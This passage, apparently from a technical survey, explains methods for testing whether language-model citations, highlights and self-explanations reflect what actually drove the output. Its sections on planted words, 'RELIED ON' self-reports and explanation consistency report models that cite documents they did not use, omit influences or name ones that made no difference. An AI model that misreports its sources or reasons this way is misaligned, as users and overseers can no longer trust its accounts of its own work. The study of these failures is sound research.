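Removing many passages at once helps with redundancy. Suppose passages A and B both name the city of a company's new office, and the model gets the city right whenever it sees either one. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because the remaining passage still supplies the answer. If each passage is instead removed independently half of the time, the model gets the city right whenever A is present, but only half of the time when A is absent. The linear fit therefore gives A a weight of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and B the same.

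C-LIME would probably miss this pair in a long input. If each trial replaced 3 of 30 passages, both members of a given pair would be replaced in less than 1% of trials, compared with 25% if each passage had a 50% chance of being removed. However, removing half of the context means the model answers an input that is much less like the original request.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two checks on such scores. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the log-probability of the original response when the tester removes the $k$ highest-scoring passages. It only tests the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores at once by comparing their predictions with what happens under random removals:

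$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(v^{(j)})\}_j,\ \left\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v^{(j)}_i\right\}_j\right),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the score of passage $i$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A score of 1 means that adding up the scores of the remaining passages always puts the removals in the right order of severity.

In the two-passage example, the fitted scores would pass the random-removal test fairly well, but the top-1 drop would be zero. The removed passage influenced the response only in that it could have supported the response if the other passage were missing. A tester who sees a low drop at $k=1$ should therefore try larger values of $k$ before concluding that the highlight is wrong.

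Both checks keep the original response and recalculate its probability, so they share the faults of teacher forcing. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) adds a check that avoids these faults. It removes the top passages, has the model write a new response, and compares that response with the original using BERTScore.

Fitting a new linear model for each response takes at least 32 runs of the language model, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues went up to 256. Their own method, AT2, learns once how to predict the effects of removal from attention weights. A language model has many attention heads, components that each assign their own weights to the earlier tokens. AT2 learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head and scores a passage by

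$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i},$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to passage $i$ while the model writes the response. The coefficients come from random removals on 2,000 training examples, with 32 removals each. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one run of the model.

The training takes about 64,000 runs, so it uses fewer runs than fitting 32 removals per response only after roughly 2,000 responses. For someone auditing a handful of outputs, the older procedure needs fewer runs.

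In tests on summaries and question answering, AT2 performed about as well as fitting the effects of many removals separately for each response. Averaging the attention heads worked much worse for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model read a football report and answered that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to that answer, while the average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2's coefficients also worked on new tasks without retraining. But AT2 needs the model's attention weights, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model that returns only text.

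Leave-one-out may also come to need less compute. It normally takes one run per passage, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the passages' scores at once.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for one generated sentence

A whole page contains many decisions, so it makes sense to explain one sentence at a time. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapt the usual highlight scores to this case. Let $y_T$ be the sentence to explain, $x_S$ the highlighted sentences of the prompt, and $F$ a function that measures how well a new output preserves $y_T$. Then

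$$\text{sufficiency} = F(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T),$$

and the faithfulness gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness. Both scores run in the opposite direction to ERASER's, because they measure how much of the sentence survives, not how much is lost. A good highlight therefore has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. Anyone comparing published figures needs to check which convention they follow.

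The researchers tried three versions of $F$. The first uses a language-inference model to test whether the new text implies the original sentence. The second takes the highest cosine similarity between the original sentence and any sentence of the new text, which avoids compressing a whole page into one embedding. The third uses the log-probability of the original sentence, rescaled so that the full prompt gives 1 and an empty prompt gives 0.

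They tested the scores on biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B, for six of the eight ways of choosing the highlight:

| How the highlight was chosen | Implication | Cosine similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to text-only models | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to pick | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| The researchers' trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
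| Llama itself, asked to pick | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching words between fact and sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Of the eight methods, word matching ranked sixth on the implication measure, second on cosine similarity and first on log-probability. Llama's own choices had a positive gap on one measure and negative gaps on the other two, where they were close to random. If a paper reported only one measure, its conclusions about word matching and about the model's insight into its own output would depend heavily on which measure it used.

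Word matching ranks low under implication, which Rezaee and colleagues treat as the gold standard because it tolerates rewording. This low rank may be due more to the measure than to the highlights. The task asks the model to write a biography strictly from the listed facts, so the fact whose wording matches a sentence is very probably its source. The researchers themselves use word matching as a rough substitute for the truth on this dataset.

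One possible reason is that their implication score ignores the "neutral" verdict and uses only the inference model's verdicts of implication and contradiction. Suppose the original sentence gives a birthplace, and after the tester removes that fact, the new biography doesn't mention one. The new text neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, so the score depends on which of the two wrong verdicts the model rates as more likely, and it may not be close to zero.

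Comprehensiveness under this measure stayed between 0.42 and 0.65 for Llama, whichever method chose the sentences to remove. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to a model's ability to write plausible text from what it learned in training. The model may therefore still generate a sentence after the highlighted input is removed, even if the highlight was right.

But memory doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed the facts chosen by word matching, the implication score was 0.54, but the log-probability score fell to 0.20. The model became much less likely to write the original sentence, which would be surprising if it could easily supply the facts from memory. Testers can reduce the problem by using invented people, since the model can't have learned anything about them.

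Trinh and colleagues handle memory by measuring what the model can do with no context at all. With $\text{Acc}$ as the share of correct answers, they define

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{top removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}.$$

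For Llama 3 8B, the top two passages chosen by a method called TokenShapley had a utility of 0.59 but a removal impact of only 0.19. Alone, they recovered more than half of the benefit of the context, but removing them had little effect because other passages could supply much of the same information. Reporting both figures reveals this redundancy. The formulas require an answer key, but for travel advice a tester could replace accuracy with a behaviour rate, such as how often the model recommends the train.

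Like ERASER's scores, the faithfulness gap depends on how much of the input the highlight covers. Rezaee and colleagues keep every sentence with a positive score (or one above a small threshold), so different methods may keep different amounts. They deliberately made the random highlights sparse, which probably contributes to those highlights' negative gaps, because removing a very short highlight leaves nearly all of the facts in the input.

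### Keeping the same amount of input

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found the same kind of fault in two measures called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. These are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that use the importance scores themselves instead of a cut-off. If a word has an importance of 0.8, Soft-NS keeps it with probability 0.8 and otherwise blanks out its internal representation. Soft-NC does the reverse and keeps it with probability 0.2. Both then measure how far the probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance

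$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

With $H_0$ as the distance after blanking the whole input, the scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Higher values are better for both measures. But a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the input, so the output changes less and Soft-NS rises. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while integrated gradients, a well-known method based on the model's internal sensitivities, kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores did better than every method in that comparison except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words.

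To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, suppose four words have scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.35. If the target is 0.5, then $\alpha = 0.5$ works, because the square roots of the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The ranking of the words doesn't change, but every method now keeps the same expected share of the input. The tester repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

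After the correction, random scores had the lowest average on the sufficiency test for both models in the main experiment. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring for generated biographies, where Huang and Chan compared the probabilities at every fifth token. Five of the eight methods scored below random on one model, and one did on the other.

Huang and Chan also found that the methods did better than random only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They are unsure whether the models need a lot of context or the methods misrank the most important words. Either way, the highlights people look at usually mark far less than half of the input, and at that length these tests gave little evidence that the methods beat chance.

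### Random highlights and the choice of replacement

Matching the amount of input makes two methods comparable, but doesn't show whether either of them is any good. For that, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each highlight with 50 random highlights of the same size. They measure how much of the model's support for its answer remains when it sees only the highlighted words:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{highlight}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})},$$

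where $s$ is the score for the original answer. The win rate is the share of random highlights that the real one beats.

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. The highlight is "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the tester deletes the other words, the score is 0.72, so the retention is $0.22/0.28 = 0.79$, and the highlight beats 92% of random highlights. If the tester keeps the same model and highlight but fills the gaps with words from other reviews, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", and the score drops to 0.61, the retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

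Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models on four classification tasks. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and highlighting method had win rates below 50%, so the highlights did worse than a typical random choice. Some were just below, at 49.4% and 49.6%, but one was 29.5%. Raw scores would not have shown this, because removing almost any text damages the output. In a separate comparison on reasoning steps, Llama-70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of 19%.

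Switching from deletion to replacement moved 5 of the 28 results for attention-based highlights across the 55% threshold the researchers use for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. Replacement isn't always the stricter test. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves little coherent text.

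Replacement can produce text that a reviewer would be unlikely to write, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", although the researchers describe it as closer to normal text than deletion. Neither method gives the true answer. They recommend reporting both and treating disagreement as uncertainty about the highlight, which seems right.

Although these were classification tasks, the design also works for free text if a behaviour rate or another scalarizer replaces $s$. Suppose a highlight marks three sentences of a long travel request as the reasons for recommending the train. The tester removes them, samples 20 pages and records how often the model still recommends the train. The tester then does the same for 50 random sets of three sentences with about the same total length. If many of these sets lower the rate just as much, the highlighted sentences aren't especially important to the recommendation.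 With two ways of removing text, the baseline requires generating $50 \times 20 \times 2 = 2{,}000$ pages, so it makes sense to explain only a few important decisions.

### Influence that passes through earlier output

Methods that keep the original response fixed can also miss indirect influence. In the earlier example, a passage led the model to write "Edinburgh", which in turn led it to mention Waverley station, but the passage got credit only for "Edinburgh".

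Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect influences with a method called CAGE. It works with any existing way of scoring inputs:

1. For each generated sentence, score the influence of every earlier sentence, in both the prompt and the output.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. Call the resulting table $A$.
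3. Add up the influence along every path from the prompt to the sentence of interest. At each step along a path, multiply the influences.

The sum over all paths has a closed form:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because influence only runs forwards in the text.

In the Edinburgh example, suppose the prompt contains the passage that names the city and a general instruction to be helpful to visitors. Suppose also that, for the sentence about Edinburgh, the passage scores 0.9 and the instruction 0.1. For the sentence about Waverley, the direct scores are 0.1 for the passage, 0.2 for the instruction and 0.7 for the sentence about Edinburgh. These direct scores make the instruction look twice as important as the passage for the Waverley sentence. With the indirect paths included, the passage gets $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9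 = 0.73$ and the instruction gets $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27$.

Walker and Ewetz compared direct scores with CAGE for five scoring methods. They inserted irrelevant sentences into maths word problems and looked at how each method explained the final answer. Their coverage measure is the fraction of relevant sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. With simple sentence removal on a small Llama model, CAGE raised coverage from 0.24 to 0.42. Across four models and the five methods, CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%.

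Coverage assumes that the model used all the relevant sentences about equally, which nobody checked. Walker and Ewetz also ran deletion tests, which don't need this assumption. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, 40 on the maths problems and 40 on two other tasks, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

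The graph simplifies a lot. Setting negative scores to zero discards cases where a passage made a sentence less likely, for example when a warning about strikes almost stopped the model from recommending the train. Walker and Ewetz did this because multiplying negative values along paths gave unstable results. They present CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation.

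CAGE makes the influences add up to 1, and every path ends in the prompt, so it always divides the full credit for a sentence among parts of the prompt, even if the model wrote the sentence almost entirely from memory. This matters more for open-ended text. To find out whether the prompt mattered at all, a tester has to remove the highlighted text and let the model write again. The new output reflects both direct and indirect influences, because its later sentences no longer build on the original response.

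## Checking citations and self-reports against what the model used

A tester produces a highlight by running a procedure on the model, whereas a citation, or a remark such as "I recommended the train because of your budget", is the model's own account of what it relied on. The tester has to measure the influence of the cited source or stated reason separately and compare the result with that account.

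### Planting words to attract a citation

In the Berlin example, a model that answers from memory and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree gives a correct citation but not a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They reason that adding an irrelevant document to the prompt should not change a faithful citation, as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them:

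1. Retrieve five Wikipedia passages for a real user's question and have the model answer with citations.
2. Pick a cited statement from the answer. Most were only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. Append the statement to a different document. This is either a random document, a retrieved one that the answer did not cite, or one that the answer cited for something else.
4. Run the model again and check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

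The old statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When it did, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had retrieved but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The 57% figure is the rate at which the model cited a document after words were planted in it. Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the test did not measure the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may have added the altered document and kept the original citation. The test also assumes that the planted words don't change how the model produces its answer, which the researchers say they did not verify.

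### The missing control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence and planted four consecutive words. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

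They also added a control, which is the same prompt without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

How much the control changes depends on which document receives the words:

- **A retrieved document that the answer did not cite.** Taking the words out restores the original prompt. If the software returns the same text each time, it also restores the original answer, which did not cite this document. The control rate is zero and the raw rate stands.
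- **A random document.** An unrelated passage might attract a citation by itself, so the researchers had to measure this. It happened in 17 of 7,625 cases.
- **A document cited for something else.** If the tester counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the answer already cited the document. The raw rates of 79% to 90% look alarming, but the effect of planting is between −10 and −21 percentage points. Counting only the sentence that the words came from gives an effect of +11 to +20 points.

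Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement, so their 55% may not have this fault.

For retrieved but uncited documents, the rates were 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions. Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one citation in seven, but the pooled figure is 145 out of 1,123, or about one in eight. On a fourth set, with passages from the web, the rate was 2.9%. Answers there were the closest to free text in the study, with about three cited sentences each. But four datasets are too few to tell whether the length of the answers or the source of the passages made the difference.

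The control was zero for these documents, so it does not explain the drop from 57% to 14%. The model, the citation format and the length of the planted text all changed. Khan and Bhuyan also dropped the filter that kept only cases in which the old statement reappeared, because the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted.

They then compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for one agent, steps of the search, but never checked the citations. All four models received the same passages. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. R-Search had higher rates than the original model on all four datasets, but the difference was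 significant only on the web passages, where its rate was 5.9% and the original model's was 2.9%.

Training for correct answers therefore did not noticeably improve the citations, though the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more. The experiment also prevented the agents from searching, which they had been trained to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 37% for the original model, so the agents may behave differently in normal use.

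### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have cited the altered passage because it was following instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain the model's words. They did not check the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

A moved citation also doesn't prove that the original was unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. The experiment measures how easily matching words lead the model to cite a document, which is a reason to distrust citations in general, but it can't show whether a particular citation in an unaltered answer is faithful.

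For that, the tester can remove the cited text. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a score that does this without needing a list of answers. It takes the fall in the statement's log-probability when the tester removes the cited sentences, as *ContextCite* does, and adds the change when the tester keeps only those sentences. With $r$ as the statement, $C$ as the full context and $E$ as the cited sentences, the terms for the full context cancel and leave

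$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The total is high when the cited sentences support the statement on their own and the rest of the context does not. As with highlights, a low total may only mean that the rest of the context repeats the information or that the model had memorized it. If the model still writes "Berlin" with no documents, memory alone can produce the answer.

Experiments on a model's internal activations fit the planting results. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied activations from one run into the other to see which affected whether the model cited the document. Changing the activation at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs.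 The activation at the answer was not among those with the largest effect. They conclude that the model may decide to cite by matching names between the document and the question, in parallel with producing the answer. But they studied one model on short factual questions and did not trace how it produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap.

### Asking the model what it relied on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, test a broader kind of self-report. They ask a model to end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and names any supplied information the answer depends on, or says "none". The information, which always points to a known answer $a_s$, may be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search result or another AI's answer.

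To measure influence, they sample one answer $a$ with the information and four without it. If $c$ of those four match $a_s$, then

$$\text{influence} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a_s \text{ and } c \leq 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ does not match } a_s \text{ or } c \geq 3, \\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Information is influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it but rarely without it. If a wrong suggestion provokes the model into correcting it, the rule counts the suggestion as non-influential, even though it changed the text. An omission is a failure to name influential information, and a false attribution is naming information that was not influential. The overall score is

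$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}}{2},$$

so a model that always names the information scores 0.5, as does one that never names it.

The researchers gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions with a user's suggestion, once correct and once wrong. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. These are some of the results, along with those of a small open model before and after training:

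| Model | Names the suggestion when influential | Names it when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5 mini seldom fails to report that a suggestion influenced its answer, but its reports carry little information because it reports an influence almost as often when the suggestion made no difference.

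The training method, CREDIT, keeps the model's own reasoning and answer and rewrites only the last line to match the measured influence. On a separate test of 105 questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. The gain was smaller, from 0.49 to 0.77, for answers that agreed with the suggestion. A report is most useful in these cases because a reader can see the agreement but not whether the model would have given the same answer anyway.

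Training the model to admit the influence in its reasoning did not have the same effect. The reasoning then scored 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50. A tester who finds honest reasoning therefore can't assume that users will see an honest answer.

The improvement also depended on which kinds of information the training included. A model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting search results, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. A model trained on four kinds improved on information hidden in a question's metadata, which it had not seen in training, but hardly improved on notes in the system prompt.

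Annotators looked at 50 false attributions by the trained Qwen model and found that 48 were for answers it would have given anyway. For example, when asked how many houses a game of Monopoly has, the model answered 32 in all four runs without a suggestion. When a user suggested 32, it wrote that it would not have given this answer without the suggestion.

These questions all have a single short answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing open-ended answers next, and note that this would first require working out which answer each piece of information supports. The rule for influence would also need to change. It works for trivia because a model tends to produce a given answer either nearly always or almost never, and only 1% to 6% of user suggestions fell in between, where the rule is undefined.

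Take the earlier case of a model that recommends flying in 30% of its pages, whether or not the parent's sister suggests it. If a page written with her suggestion recommends flying, the chance that at most one of four pages without it does the same is

$$0.7^4 + 4 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^3 \approx 65\%.$$

The rule would usually call a suggestion influential even when it had no effect. With free text, it is better to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the suggestion, as in the budget example.

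### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

Removing information from the input tests only the information that researchers chose to remove. Agreement measures cover the whole input by comparing the words that influence the answer with the words that influence the explanation.

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed one called CC-SHAP. For each output token $t$, they estimate how much every input token $j$ raised or lowered its probability, using Shapley values $\phi_j^t$ (which average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens). They scale these values and average them over the $T$ output tokens:

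$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t.$$

This gives one list of contributions for the answer, $C_A$, and another for the explanation, $C_E$. The CC-SHAP score is the cosine similarity of the two lists.

For example, suppose the contributions of "small children", "loving trains" and "tight budget" to a recommendation are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If their contributions to the explanation are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is $0.18/0.54 \approx 0.33$, compared with 1 for identical lists.

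Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training, but scores showed no clear trend with model size. The existing tests gave very different results. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example.

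The scaling step is a weakness for long explanations because it gives each output token the same total weight. A word like "the" counts as much as "budget", even if the input hardly affected "the".

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, avoid this by calculating importance for the whole text at once. They measure how much each input token affects the summed log-probability of the output, the same teacher-forced sum that *ContextCite* uses. Each input token gets one importance score for the answer and one for the explanation. They then compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$, and there are $m$ tokens,

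$$\text{CC}_{\text{sp}} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

They applied this to more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. Agreement was usually low and varied a good deal between explanations of the same answer. For the larger model on commonsense questions, with importance scores from LIME, the average correlation was 0.18. The best of five explanations averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. Cosine similarity separated the best from the worst much less, at 0.087 and 0.077. Explanations of correct answers did not score noticeably higher than those of wrong ones.

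The researchers paired the best and worst explanations of each answer and trained the model to prefer the best. This raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.21 with little change in accuracy. Training on the best explanations alone lowered the average score to 0.11.

But the gains largely disappeared when the researchers measured importance with a different method. LIME and a version of integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first out of five only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would give the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. A tester who uses one method to pick the most self-consistent explanation therefore has little reason to expect the other method to rank the same one first.

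Summed log-probability works for an output of any length, but it gives a page of advice only one ranking for all its decisions. Admoni and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. For open-ended tasks, they suggest combining the scores over selected spans of the answer. In the travel advice, a tester could compare the scores for the sentence that recommends the train with those for the sentence that gives the reason.

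### Self-consistency is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP, like the tests that compare outputs, measures self-consistency and not faithfulness. CC-SHAP also doesn't check what the explanation says. If "tight budget" strongly affects both the recommendation and the explanation, the score can be high even when the explanation gets the budget's effect backwards.

They regard similar contributions as necessary for faithfulness, which is questionable. A model might recommend the train on this route to almost everyone and give that as its explanation. The explanation could be accurate even if it depends on different words in the request from those that slightly shifted the recommendation. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is false.

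The objection matters less for removal tests of simple claims. If the explanation is that the answer depended on a suggestion, rerunning the model without the suggestion tests that claim directly, even if no one knows how the model processed the suggestion internally. The objection matters more when the explanation is a chain of reasoning, because different chains can lead to the same outputs.

### Looking for the explanation's concepts inside the model

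Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, try to meet the objection by checking the explanation against the model's internal states:

1. A second language model extracts the concepts $c_1, \dots, c_p$ that the explanation gives as reasons.
2. For each concept, the tester calculates a score $I(c_i)$ for whether it appears in selected internal states, or whether changing it there affects the answer.
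3. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts with a positive result:

$$F = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \left[I(c_i) > 0\right].$$

They tested the method on two kinds of task. The first requires two steps of factual reasoning, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. If the explanation names Ingmar Bergman as the director, a tool that translates the model's internal states into words should find Bergman in them while the model works out "Sweden". On one dataset, this held for 68.8% of Gemma-2-27B's explanations of correct answers and 51.1% of a Mistral model's. Finding Bergman doesn't prove that the model used him to reach the answer, since it may also have linked *Persona* directly to Sweden.

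The second task was classifying news articles and legal documents, where the method does test for an effect. The researchers subtract a concept from the internal states with increasing strength and fit a line to the probability of the chosen label. If the concept supports the label, the probability should fall and the slope should be negative. But the paper's formula counts positive slopes as evidence of importance, so anyone implementing it should check the sign. Gemma-2-9B scored 96.0% on correctly classified news articles but 56.0% on legal documents, so a score on one task is a poor guide to the score on another.

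The score also ignores omissions. An explanation that names one minor concept and leaves out the decisive one can score 100%.

Bhan and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks, and their classification method needs a list of concepts prepared in advance and the probability of a label. For travel advice, a tester with an open model could weaken the concept of a tight budget inside the model and use how often it still recommends the train in place of that probability. The tester would need a new batch of pages for every concept and every strength of weakening.

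## Testing an explanation by predicting outputs on changed inputs

A tester who can't look inside a model can still check whether its explanations help people predict what it will do. If a model's explanation for recommending the train is that a family has a tight budget, a reader should be able to predict its advice to another family on a tight budget. Counterfactual simulatability is how well readers can make such predictions.

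### The original test with yes-or-no questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered "no" to that question. The explanation was a reasonable account of Morocco, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

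The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes new questions that it should help with.
3. A person decides which answer the explanation implies for each new question. If it implies none, the question is dropped.
4. The original model answers the remaining questions, and the tester compares its answers with the person's predictions.

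Write $C^*$ for the remaining questions, $h_e(x')$ for the answer that a reader of explanation $e$ predicts for question $x'$, $o_{x'}$ for the model's actual answer, and $\alpha$ for a measure of similarity between two questions. The two scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{mean}_{x' \neq x''}\ \alpha(x', x'').$$

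An explanation scores higher on generality when it applies to a wider range of questions, so "Humans do not eat meat" would score higher than "Muslims do not eat pork".

The third step is difficult because people disagree about what an explanation implies. When a model compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a person, some annotators thought they could infer how it would answer a question about turtles and sharks, and others did not. Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether the explanation logically implies an answer, and let them fill gaps with ordinary knowledge. Even so, agreement was only moderate on one dataset and fair on the other.

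On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. To check that the score can detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

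People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Among different explanations for the same question, the average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.388 and 0.376, so disagreement among raters does not explain the near-zero result. Noise in the precision scores may have contributed, since each score rests on a small number of usable questions. Still, the result does not suggest that training models to write explanations people like will also make the models easier to predict.

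### From one answer to a set of possible outputs

Chen and colleagues left generated text to future work, since a reader can't predict its exact wording. They suggested showing readers the model's real output among fakes and asking them to pick it out. For a summarization model, if the explanation were that "named entities are important", the fake summaries would contain no names.

Limpijankit and colleagues chose another solution. Their reader predicts a set of possible outputs, consisting of every text that contains what the explanation says matters. They first split the explanation $e$ into atomic units $a$, such as "the key event" or "quotes from those involved". With $O$ as the set of all possible outputs, the prediction for an altered input $x'$ is

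$$h_e(x') = \{\, o \in O : \text{every unit } a \in e \cap x' \text{ is also in } o \,\}.$$

An altered input counts only if it contains every unit of the explanation. For the inputs that count, precision is the share of units that appear in the model's new output $M(x')$:

$$\text{usable}(x') = \left[\text{every } a \in e \text{ is in } x'\right], \qquad \text{precision}(x') = \frac{|\{a \in e : a \in M(x')\}|}{|\{a \in e\}|}.$$

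Generality is one minus the average cosine similarity between usable inputs, as in the yes-or-no version.

For example, suppose a model explains that its summary should give the main event, the date, a quote and a key figure. A tester has three new articles:

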